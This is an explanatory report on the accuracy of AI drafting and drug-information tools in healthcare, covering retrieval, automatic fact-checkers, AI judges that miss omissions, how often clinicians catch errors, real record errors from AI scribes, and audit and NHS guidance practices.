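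Drafting tools need a different instruction, because a draft has to report what the source contains. If a record lists an unfamiliar drug, the model should copy the name exactly and mark it for the doctor to check.

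## Supplying reference texts and checking output automatically

Instructions to be careful or to admit uncertainty cannot supply a fact that a model never learned. In the NHS medication reviews, the product label would have given gpt-oss-120b the contents of Monomil XL, which an instruction to be accurate would not. Retrieval adds such texts to the prompt, while automatic checkers look for evidence for each statement in a finished draft, and both methods depend on finding the right passage.

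### From question to cited answer

Kazemzadeh, Mokhtari Dizaji and colleagues (2025), in *DrugRAG*, found that several models repeatedly confused two allergy remedies, Tavist and Tavist ND. Tavist contains clemastine, which often causes drowsiness, while Tavist ND contains loratadine, which rarely does. Suppose a clinician asks a retrieval tool whether a patient on Tavist can drive:

1. The software searches its collection for the product's text. It may return the label for Tavist ND.
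2. The software selects passages. It usually cuts long documents into pieces, ranks the pieces by how closely they match the question, and keeps the top few. The label may be out of date, or an important exception may be in a piece that the software left out.
3. The model writes an answer, ideally from those passages alone. It may misread them or fill a gap from training.
4. The model cites a source for each claim. The source may be real and relevant without supporting the claim.

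Picking the wrong product is an especially hard error to notice because the answer can match the passage and the link can open even though the advice is about another drug. Software can reduce this risk by matching the name to an entry in a drug database before it searches, and by showing the product, formulation and date of the text beside the answer. The prompt can also instruct the model to indicate when the passages do not answer the question. These precautions are sensible, but none of the studies below tested them separately.

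A model given the right reference text can still answer wrongly, because it has to apply the text to the patient. Kousar and colleagues got wrong answers even after adding dosing facts to their questions about painkillers.

### How much retrieval helps

Kazemzadeh and colleagues gave models 141 multiple-choice questions from a preparation course for the US pharmacist licensing exam. OpenAI's o3 picked three to six key terms from each question, and a service called Medical Chat returned up to 200 words of drug information. The model being tested then answered the question with that text in its prompt.

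| Model | Correct without retrieval | Correct with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46% | 67% |
| Bio-Medical Llama 3 8B | 46% | 59% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 61% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 72% | 79% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | 84% |

All five models improved when given text from Medical Chat, which is itself an AI product. Medical Chat scored 85% on the same questions without help, while o3 scored 89%. None of the five models beat Medical Chat even with its text, so some of their gain may have come from repeating a stronger model's conclusions. The researchers acknowledge this possible circularity. GPT-5 scored 92% without retrieval, and they did not test whether retrieval would raise that score.

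*A collaborative large language model for drug analysis* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces DrugGPT, a system of three cooperating models. One works out what information a question needs, another extracts it from Drugs.com, the NHS website and PubMed (a database of medical research), and a third writes an answer that shows its evidence.

The largest gains came on questions that a reference work can answer. When asked whether two drugs interact, DrugGPT was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 62.8% for GPT-4 and 68.1% for Claude 3 Opus. Half of the 1,000 pairs interacted, so guessing would score about 50%. On US medical licensing questions, DrugGPT scored 88.2%, only 1.4 points higher than Claude 3 Opus.

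DrugGPT did much less well when it had to list suitable drugs for patients in real conversations with doctors. Only 48.3% of its suggestions matched the doctors', and it named 35.3% of the drugs the doctors had recommended. These figures overstate its errors, because a drug the doctor didn't recommend may still be suitable, but they are a better guide to its performance on open questions than the 97.1%. The comparison models are old and had no access to the reference texts. DrugGPT also had special tuning and prompts, so retrieval may not account for the whole difference between it and those models.

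### OpenEvidence and pharmacists

OpenEvidence partners with the JAMA Network, the *New England Journal of Medicine* and Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews. OpenEvidence is widely used, but Pharmacy Times' *AI and Drug Information* (2026) found only two studies in PubMed that tested the accuracy of the tool's drug information.

Ipema and colleagues gave five chatbots 30 questions that drug information pharmacists had already answered. Three pharmacists scored the replies for completeness, accuracy, evidence, appropriateness and relevance. OpenEvidence had the highest average score of the chatbots, 17.82 out of 25, compared with 15.72 for ChatGPT. All five chatbots scored significantly lower than the drug information pharmacists.

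The other study, by Surbaugh and Moeller, covered the dosing of long-acting antipsychotic injections. OpenEvidence was 95% accurate and ChatGPT 40%. Most of the four tools' errors concerned missed doses, where the right advice depends on the product and on how late the injection is. The label gives these details, which a model may not have retained from training. But OpenEvidence's 95% reflects one error in about 20 questions, so its true accuracy could be as low as 75%.

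As Pharmacy Times describes them, neither study compared OpenEvidence with a conventional drug database. A hospital that already pays for such a database can test both with the same questions from its medicines information archive, and record how long each takes and how often each is right.

### Invented references and irrelevant ones

A citation can fail because the source does not exist or does not support the claim. Software can check whether a link opens or an article appears in PubMed, but a person or another model has to read the source to check whether it supports the claim.

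Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024) describes an early test in which Stanford University researchers put 1,200 medical questions to five models, split each answer into statements, and checked whether any source in the answer supported each one. Four of the models invented a significant proportion of their web addresses. The fifth, GPT-4 with web search, did not, but up to 30% of its statements had no support in the sources it cited.

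In one answer, GPT-4 recommended a starting energy of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, which sends current through the heart in one direction. The source it cited covered only biphasic defibrillators, which send current in both directions and use less energy. A reader who checked only that the source was about defibrillators would not have noticed the mismatch.

Nearly half of GPT-4's answers contained at least one unsupported statement. If 30% of statements were unsupported and scattered at random, only 17% of five-statement answers would be fully supported (0.7⁵). The actual share was more than half, which suggests that unsupported statements cluster in particular answers. Finding one bad citation is therefore a good reason to check the others in the same answer.

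These figures are for models from early 2024, and newer models may do much better. A buyer should ask the vendor for current figures on the share of references that exist and the share of statements that their references support.

### Checking a draft statement by statement

Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, describe software that checks a hospital summary against the patient's record:

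1. A language model splits the draft into short statements, such as "The patient was intubated due to worsening septic shock."
2. The model splits the notes in the record into short facts in the same way.
3. For each statement, the software finds the most relevant facts, up to 50 of them.
4. An AI judge labels the statement "supported", "not supported" or "not addressed", and explains why.

In this example, the nursing notes record that staff intubated the patient for a procedure, so the judge marked the statement "not supported". It accepted 27 of the other 29 statements in that summary and flagged the remaining two.

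Researchers tested VeriFact on summaries for 100 patients, and three clinicians labelled each statement. HLTH's *Stanford’s VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026) reports that the published version agreed with the clinicians on 93.2% of statements, while the clinicians' highest agreement with each other was 88.5%.

This does not show that the checker is better than a clinician. The researchers compared the checker's verdicts with the clinicians' majority view, which smooths out individual mistakes, but compared the clinicians with one another. The preprint's top figure of 92.7% was the best of 72 combinations of settings, all scored on the same patients. The rarity of errors also inflates raw agreement, as it does between human reviewers. In the example summary, a program that called every statement "supported" would have matched the judge on 90% of them.

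The clinicians' own labels are least reliable for unsupported statements, which are the errors that matter. On statements that at least one clinician had marked "not supported", agreement was only 31% to 34%. Selecting statements this way lowers the figure, because a two-to-one split counts as one-third agreement. Still, the figure suggests that all three clinicians rarely rejected the same statement.

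The search matters as much as the judge. Agreement for the best-performing combination fell from 92.7% to 72.8% with five facts per statement instead of 50. The order of the facts can matter too. One statement attributed a patient's confusion to taking Ambien, a sleeping drug, instead of methadone, although the doctors' notes attributed it to an infection. The judge rejected the statement when the software listed seven facts by relevance, but accepted it when the software listed the same facts by date.

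The checker also treats everything in the record as true, including old entries that were later corrected. It did worse on summaries written by doctors, partly because the doctors knew things that were not in the available notes. A clinician who adds a fact from the bedside to an AI draft could therefore trigger a false alarm. The records come from one Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012 and are mainly intensive care notes and scan reports (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026, *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC*). A hospital with different records should repeat the test on those records.

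### Why most flags can be false alarms

Suppose that 2% of the statements in a hospital's drafts are false. A checker has 90% sensitivity, meaning that it flags 90% of the false statements, and 95% specificity, meaning that it leaves 95% of the true ones alone. For every 1,000 statements:

- 20 are false, and the checker flags 18 of them (20 × 0.90).
- 980 are true, and the checker flags 49 of them (980 × 0.05).
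- The clinician sees 67 flags, of which 18, or about 27%, are real errors.

The AI summaries in the VeriFact test typically contained 28 statements each. At that length, clinicians would see almost two flags per draft and find a real error in about half of the drafts, assuming no draft had more than one. That may be tolerable if each flag comes with the relevant passage from the record and takes seconds to resolve.

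This checker gives the right verdict on 94.9% of statements, but a program that never flags anything would be right on 98%. A vendor's accuracy or agreement figure is therefore of little use without the sensitivity and specificity. The table shows the effect of changing one figure at a time.

| False statements | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flags per 1,000 statements | Flags that are real errors |
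|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 95% | 67 | 27% |
| 2% | 100% | 95% | 69 | 29% |
| 2% | 90% | 99% | 28 | 65% |
| 0.5% | 90% | 95% | 54 | 8% |

Catching every error barely changes the share of flags that are real, while cutting false alarms from 5% to 1% more than doubles it. The last row shows that as drafts improve, a smaller share of the same checker's flags are real.

### Tests that make detection look easy

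Developers often test a checker by planting errors for it to find. *Fact-Controlled Diagnosis of Hallucinations in Medical Text Summarization* (BN, Shing and colleagues, 2025) compared planted errors with natural ones. The researchers planted errors by removing a fact from a conversation but leaving it in the summary, where it was now unsupported. Trained scribes marked the natural errors in summaries written by models. The table shows how closely each detector's score tracked the number of errors, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

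| Method | Planted errors | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| FENICE, a general-purpose detector | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| AlignScore, a general-purpose detector | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| One prompt that asks a model to list unsupported facts | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Split the summary into facts and look for each in the full conversation | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Split both texts into facts and have a model match them | 0.43 | 0.36 |

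FENICE was the best at detecting planted errors but was nearly useless on natural ones. Splitting both texts into facts, as VeriFact does, worked about equally well on both kinds. Its correlation was still modest (0.36), and a variant that matched facts by numerical similarity did about the same (0.37). Vendors should therefore show results on errors from real drafts.

Kwok, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *MEDFABRIC*, identify two more ways a test can make a detector look more accurate than it is. Some test sets pair true answers written by people with false ones written by models, so a detector can succeed by recognising the writing style. On one such set, a simple program that used only surface features was right 80% to 88% of the time. Many tests also give the detector the exact passage that settles the question, whereas a real product has to find it.

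The researchers used a model to write 646 pairs of answers about medical research. The two answers in a pair usually differed by a single word or number. On their scoring measure, random guessing gets about 50% and returning the same verdict every time gets 33%. A strong model scored 91% when given the right passage and about 35% when given a wrong one. The best detector without a passage scored about 60%, so a checker given a wrong passage can do worse than one given none.

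Kwok and colleagues then had the software withhold a verdict when the passage shared few words with the question. When half the passages were wrong, this raised the score on the remaining cases from 61% to 74%. But their wrong passages shared almost no words with the question. A label for the right drug in the wrong formulation would share most of the question's words, so this safeguard would probably miss the mistakes that matter most in a drug search.

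Reversed negatives were the hardest errors to catch. A representative detector caught 58.8% of them, compared with 76.5% of changed numbers. This is worrying for clinical notes, because many of the hallucinations in the CREOLA test were negations. Tests should include pairs such as "has chest pain" and "has no chest pain" as well as altered doses.

Using several models as judges may help catch hallucinations. In *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, five models checked facts in summaries of cancer research. Their verdicts agreed most closely with those of experts (a kappa of 0.67) when at least four models had to accept a fact. Requiring more models to accept a fact let through fewer claims that the experts considered hallucinations.

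Some systems also correct what they flag. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes software that splits an answer into facts, searches for new passages about each, and rewrites any that seem false, for up to three rounds. If the search returns a wrong passage, such software could replace a correct dose with an incorrect one. For doses, showing the clinician the flag and the passage is safer than silently applying the correction.

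### AI judges miss what is missing

VeriFact can't find omissions, because it examines only statements in the draft. Many hospitals and vendors instead ask an AI judge to read the whole note and grade it. *Artificial Authority*, a review of AI judges in healthcare, cites a test in which a judge's scores for record summaries on the PDSQI-9 scale closely matched clinicians' scores (an intraclass correlation of 0.818). The judge took 22 seconds per summary, compared with about ten minutes for the physicians. But agreement on overall quality does not show that a judge would notice a specific omission, such as a missing allergy.

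*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested LLM judges on 495 pairs of notes. Each pair contained a complete, accurate note and a copy with one error. The error was an omitted fact in 293 pairs and an added or altered fact in 202. Fox and colleagues tried eight judge designs, varying the instructions, the answer format and the number of runs. The judges ranked the flawed copy below the original in 79% to 94% of pairs with an added or altered fact, but in only 50% to 63% of pairs with an omission. Ties counted as half, and random guessing would score 50%.

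Omissions are harder for the judge to detect than invented sentences, probably because an omission leaves no text to compare with the transcript. Fox and colleagues therefore had a model list the facts in the transcript first, then look for each one in the note. They did this both as a series of separate steps and as one long prompt with the same instructions.

| Method | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Complete notes that it flagged |
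|---|---|---|
| Score for accuracy and completeness, eight runs combined | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Yes-or-no verdict on the same question, eight runs combined | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| List the facts, then check each in separate steps | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| List and check the facts in one long prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The yes-or-no judge caught the most omissions, but only because it flagged so many notes of every kind. Listing the facts first helped, yet even the long prompt passed 63 of every 100 notes that had an omission. A clean result from such a checker is therefore weak evidence that a note is complete. The separate steps have the advantage of naming the missing fact and its severity, but the long prompt cost about a tenth as much per note when each consultation had one note. When the model had no room to reason before answering, the long prompt ranked omissions little better than chance.

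The researchers built their test the same way, by listing facts and checking them, which could favor their method. They respond that a simpler procedure with different prompts ranked the pairs about as well. A physician on the team, blinded to which judge had said what, also sided with the separate-steps method in all ten disagreements he reviewed, including one involving a missing clindamycin allergy. Given Fox's commercial interest, an independent replication would be welcome.

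Both methods failed when the missing fact appeared elsewhere in the note, such as a finding left out of the examination section but mentioned in the assessment. The cut-offs that worked in the test did not work on real notes from commercial scribes, so a hospital has to set its own.

A doctor's note is a poor reference standard for that exercise. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written reference notes with their transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note, most often a missing fact. A list of facts drawn from the transcript is a better standard. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* takes a similar approach to clinical summaries, using a jury of models to check whether key facts are present.

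A hospital could start by listing the facts whose omission would do the most harm, such as allergies, medicines started or stopped, and follow-up. In the invented consultation about a cough, the list would include "stopped apixaban a week ago because of nosebleeds". The checker could then look for that specific fact in the draft, whereas a judge asked only whether anything was missing could easily pass a note that left it out.

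## Clinician review and monitoring in use

Automatic checkers miss many errors, so the safety of a drafting tool usually depends on clinicians reading and correcting every draft before they sign it. In one experiment, physicians missed about two thirds of the flawed drafts. A hospital that relies on this review needs to measure how many errors the review catches and keep checking notes after clinicians sign them.

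### How many errors physicians catch

In 2025 Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care physicians to review, edit and "send" AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four drafts contained a serious error. One misspelled a drug's name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and one missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to a stomach bug.

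In the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies containing four errors. Each error was missed by at least 13 of them, and only one physician corrected all four. Only five noticed the problem with the reply about ketoacidosis. Yet 90% said they trusted the drafts, and 75% thought them safe to use.

Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that 35% to 45% of the 20 physicians sent the flawed drafts without edits. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least four physicians must have edited each flawed draft and still sent it with the error. Edits are therefore weak evidence that someone checked a draft.

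The study was small and had no comparison group writing replies from scratch, so it cannot show how many of these mistakes the physicians would have made unaided. Clinicians may do better with a scribe's draft, because they took part in the conversation it describes. However, more than a fifth of the drafts in the experiment were flawed, and clinicians may be less alert to serious errors if these are rarer in practice.

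A pilot at NYU Langone Health in New York suggests the same. Residents edited a smaller share of AI-generated hospital summaries than of physician-written ones, but attending physicians found more inaccuracies in the AI-generated ones, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots edited almost every AI-drafted message they used. Biro and colleagues' results show why frequent editing alone is not reassuring.

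A hospital's estimate of risk depends heavily on the share of errors that clinicians catch. Suppose an AI scribe writes 1,000 drafts a week and 50 contain a serious error. If clinicians catch 95% of these, two or three a week reach the record. If they catch a third, about 33 do.

### Why fluent errors are easy to miss

People check a system less carefully when it is usually right. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at UCSF, doubts that anyone who has read 49 perfect notes will be fully attentive to the fiftieth (*AI scribes fail to note patient experiences, U.K. review finds*, Medical Economics, 2026). He also thinks writing a note takes more active thought than reading one. While typing, he used to remember questions he had forgotten to ask.

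A plausible draft can also anchor a clinician to the diagnosis it suggests. A physician who reads a sensible reply that blames a child's symptoms on a stomach virus may be less likely to consider ketoacidosis than one who starts with the symptoms. Fatigue and heavy workloads make this worse, and they are also why many clinicians want the tool.

A more accurate tool may therefore reduce errors in signed notes by less than it reduces errors in drafts. Suppose an update halves the share of drafts with an error, from 10% to 5%, but clinicians review less carefully and catch 20% of those errors instead of 60%. Then 4% of signed notes contain an error both before and after the update.

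Wachter suggests a confidence signal on each note, green when the system's confidence is high and yellow when a word was unclear or the system found a conflict. The signal could direct clinicians' attention to doubtful passages, but it could also encourage them to skip the green notes, and models can assign high confidence to wrong output. A hospital should test such a signal with planted errors before relying on it.

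A hospital can use the same kind of test to measure what share of errors its own staff catch. Clinicians review drafts from acted consultations at their normal speed, without knowing which drafts contain planted errors. Planting errors in real patients' drafts would be too dangerous, because a missed error could enter the patient's record.

### What trials and audits have recorded

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), a randomised trial in *NEJM AI*, assigned 238 outpatient physicians to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, Nabla or their usual way of working for two months. Time spent writing notes, the main outcome, fell by 9.5% with Nabla relative to the control group and did not change significantly with DAX.

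The trial's evidence on accuracy comes from a survey in which physicians reported clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally", with average scores of 2.7 for DAX and 2.8 for Nabla on a five-point scale. The trial recorded one adverse event, which was mild.

Physicians used the scribes in about 15,250 visits, with one reported adverse event. That count may understate the harm, because it includes only what somebody noticed and reported, and a falsely recorded allergy may do no harm until an emergency years later. The survey has a similar weakness, since physicians cannot report errors they missed. The pilot by Taylor and colleagues does too, because physicians rated their own drafts.

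Physicians also differ in how much of the documentation they correct. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey that included 141 British general practitioners who used AI scribes, 41% corrected nearly all of it and 16% corrected a tenth or less. Users reported more errors when several patients or carers were in the room and when patients had complex histories.

The summarising tool inside Epic's records software appears to make many more errors. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) summarises a preprint by Bodanki, Capone and colleagues, who evaluated the tool across seven hospitals. The headline figure is the share of individual facts flagged, not the share of summaries with a hallucination. The researchers' detection software flagged 11.79% of 40,452 facts, which they call atomic content units, in 671 summaries, or about seven of the 60 facts in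 an average summary.

The software made these judgements, and its final validation covered only five summaries. Physicians agreed with it on 96.95% of the 295 facts in them and disagreed on nine. If the five summaries were typical, the true rate would be about 9% if all nine disagreements were false alarms and about 15% if all nine were missed hallucinations.

The tool used an average of 5.8% of the available notes. Much of a hospital record is repeated text, so the tool may have missed less than 94% of the useful information, but it could easily have missed an important old diagnosis. When the researchers generated 385 summaries a second time, only 37.9% of the pairs had the same meaning. One changed fact in a summary of 60 could be enough to make a pair differ.

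Hughes, writing for TechTarget, covered a study that concluded more favourably that hospitals may be able to use AI summaries of hospital stays safely with appropriate guardrails. The study also called for urgent safety evaluation before anyone tries to show benefits at scale.

### Errors that patients found

Healthwatch England, the statutory patient watchdog, published its findings on scribes in July 2026, and they drew press attention at the end of August. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, describes four errors:

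- A test result read "null demyelination", meaning that it showed no damage to the coating of the nerves. The scribe dropped "null", and the patient was told they had the condition.
- A scribe replaced a prescribed drug with one that had a similar name.
- A summary left out a consultant's instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medication.
- A scribe recorded a doctor telling a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

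Healthwatch's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) reports that several patients noticed errors that a health professional had missed, which is direct evidence that review sometimes fails. The report draws on 44 stories from people who chose to respond, so it cannot give an error rate. Healthwatch also says it is unclear whether AI scribes' summaries contain more or fewer inaccuracies than clinicians' own notes.

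Patients are an unreliable safeguard, partly because many do not know when a clinician is using an AI scribe. Healthwatch commissioned a poll of 4,039 adults, of whom 2,795 had had an appointment in the past year. Nearly 90% of those 2,795 were not aware of a scribe being used. That figure will include patients whose clinician did not use a scribe as well as patients whose clinician used one without mentioning it.

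### How a false diagnosis entered a record

In *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, Nolan (2025) traced an error in the record of a healthy London man in his mid-20s who had been to hospital with severe tonsillitis. His general practice used Annie, a tool from Anima Health that summarises incoming documents for staff to check.

1. Annie generated a summary that did not mention tonsillitis. It recorded chest pain, likely angina and type 2 diabetes, and listed drugs with their doses. The hospital's address was "456 Care Road" in "Health City".
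2. A member of staff spotted the mistake and began to correct it, but was distracted and saved the original version.
3. The patient received an invitation to a diabetic eye screening, presumably because of the false diagnosis.
4. At a routine blood test the next day, a nurse questioned the diagnosis. The patient requested his full record and found the entry, labelled as generated by "Annie AI".

An NHS representative called this a "one-off case of human error". That describes the second step, but the reviewer had noticed the mistake and the software still allowed the uncorrected version into the record. An ordinary program could have checked the hospital's name against a list of real hospitals. The address looks like placeholder text, though Anima did not explain where it came from.

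*Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026) relays an Australian case from the broadcaster ABC. Rebecca Green's urologist sent her family doctor a letter saying that she took small doses of psychedelic mushrooms, and that this might explain earlier bleeding around her kidney. She had never taken them, and she feared the claim would affect her compensation for a workplace injury. The urologist apologised and corrected the letter, but could not determine exactly how the claim had got in. A saved recording, transcript and first draft could have shown where it came from.

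Such errors persist because many people read and reuse records. Correcting the urologist's copy of a letter does not correct the family doctor's, and other clinicians may copy a false diagnosis into their own notes. Coiera and Fraile-Navarro describe scribes as a "gateway technology" because other software, including other AI tools, acts on what they record. An automatic checker that treats the record as correct would count the London man's false entry as evidence of diabetes. A correction should therefore go to everyone who received the original, and staff should search for later notes, codes and appointments based on it.

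### What to log

For each draft, the hospital or vendor should save:

- the model version, settings and full prompt, including the note template
- the transcript or source record and, if privacy rules permit, the audio
- the draft as the clinician first saw it
- the signed text, with the times at which the clinician opened and signed it.

The hospital should save the draft because generating it again may produce different text, as happened with the Epic tool's summaries. Audio is the most sensitive item, so the hospital should agree with the vendor on a retention period long enough for audits and early complaints.

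Many vendors can report how much clinicians edit, as in Taylor and colleagues' pilot. A fall in editing is ambiguous, because it can mean better drafts or less careful review. The saved drafts allow a more useful measure:

catch rate = 1 − (draft errors still in the signed notes ÷ all errors in the drafts)

If auditors find 40 serious errors in a sample of drafts and 26 remain in the signed versions, clinicians caught 14 of them, a catch rate of 35%. The auditors need to check the drafts against the transcript, because otherwise they would miss many of the same errors the clinicians missed. They should also count any errors that clinicians introduced while editing.

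Opening and signing times can show that a clinician signed a note too quickly to have read it, such as a 600-word note signed five seconds after opening. A longer gap does not prove that the clinician read the note.

### Retest after every change

The hospital should keep a fixed set of recorded consultations, patient records and drug questions, each with a list of the facts or answers that a good output must contain. It should rerun the set whenever the vendor changes the model, prompt, template, speech recognition or reference texts. Running it monthly as well would help catch unannounced changes.

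The hospital should run each case several times to allow for ordinary variation. It should look at individual cases as well as the total, since a new version can correct ten minor omissions but introduce one wrong dose. It should also withhold the cases from the vendor, who could otherwise tune the product to pass them.

Real incidents are a good source of new test cases. After the demyelination error, a hospital could add several cases in which negative results are worded unusually. It should report results on the original cases separately so that those results remain comparable over time.

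### Sample signed notes and set a threshold

A fixed test cannot show how the tool performs with new patients or how carefully clinicians review its drafts. To assess both, auditors check a random sample of signed notes against the transcripts each month. They can add notes from visits that involve several people or a complex history, but should report those results separately.

The hospital should decide before launch what result would make it suspend the tool. Suppose 2% of signed notes contained a serious error during the pilot, and auditors check 200 notes a month. They would expect to find four notes with serious errors. If the hospital suspends use at nine or more:

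| True rate of notes with a serious error | Chance of reaching the threshold in one month |
|---|---|
| 2%, as in the pilot | 2% |
| 5% | 67% |

The hospital would suspend an unchanged tool about once every four years, and would detect a rise to 5% within two months about 89% of the time. A lower threshold would detect problems sooner but cause more false alarms. These figures assume that the auditors find every error and that the pilot's 2% rate is accurate, so the pilot needs a large sample too. The 2% rate also has to be acceptable, because this rule detects only deterioration.

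The hospital should also suspend the tool after some single events, without waiting for the monthly count, such as a draft error that seriously harms a patient or a fault that puts one patient's details in another's note. It can limit the suspension to the affected template or clinic if the log shows that the problem is confined to it. Staff need a practised way of writing notes without the tool, or managers will be reluctant to switch it off.

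### What official guidance requires

In England, the main document is NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*. NHS England's separate advice, *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, says users must check notes and letters before adding them to the record. NHS clinical safety requirements apply to all digital products, whether or not the law treats them as medical devices.

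| Step | Position in England |
|---|---|
| Clinician checks each draft | Required before the text enters the record |
| Safety case, hazard log and monitoring plan | Required under the NHS clinical safety standard DCB0160 |
| Audits of notes and reviews of incident reports | Guidance tells organisations to do both, but gives no sample size |
| Incident reporting | Manufacturers of medical devices must report serious incidents to the regulator; NHS organisations should report concerns |
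| Saving the prompt, model version, settings, draft and edits | Advised here; the guidance tells buyers to ask how long recordings, transcripts and outputs are kept |
| Rerunning a fixed test set after updates | Advised here; the guidance asks only for a process to review changes in functionality |
| A threshold for suspending use | Advised here; the guidance sets no error rate |

NHS England also tells organisations to collect and analyse their own monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. A vendor's dashboard is therefore not enough.

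Reports conflict on whether AI scribes are medical devices. Stanciuc reports that the UK regulator, the MHRA, has not classified them as medical devices, but an Imperial College London professor told Nolan in 2025 that most scribes in common use were registered in Class I, the lowest-risk class. Under NHS England's guidance, a product's status depends on the purpose its manufacturer gives it, so buyers have to check each product's registration and stated purpose.

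US regulation is less settled. A recent federal rule removed some disclosure requirements for certified records software, according to Becker's Hospital Review, although Epic said it would keep providing its AI documentation. A draft bill from Senator Bill Cassidy would clarify which federal agency oversees AI tools in healthcare. Coiera and Fraile-Navarro list re-evaluation after model updates only as a possible future rule.

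Since September 2025, Texas has required practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to review all AI-generated records and tell patients about the AI. Medical Economics reports that some lawyers think the law covers any note written with AI assistance. Elsewhere, the duty to review may come from the vendor's contract. A US hospital should treat the logging, retesting and suspension steps above as advice, and ask its lawyers what state law requires.
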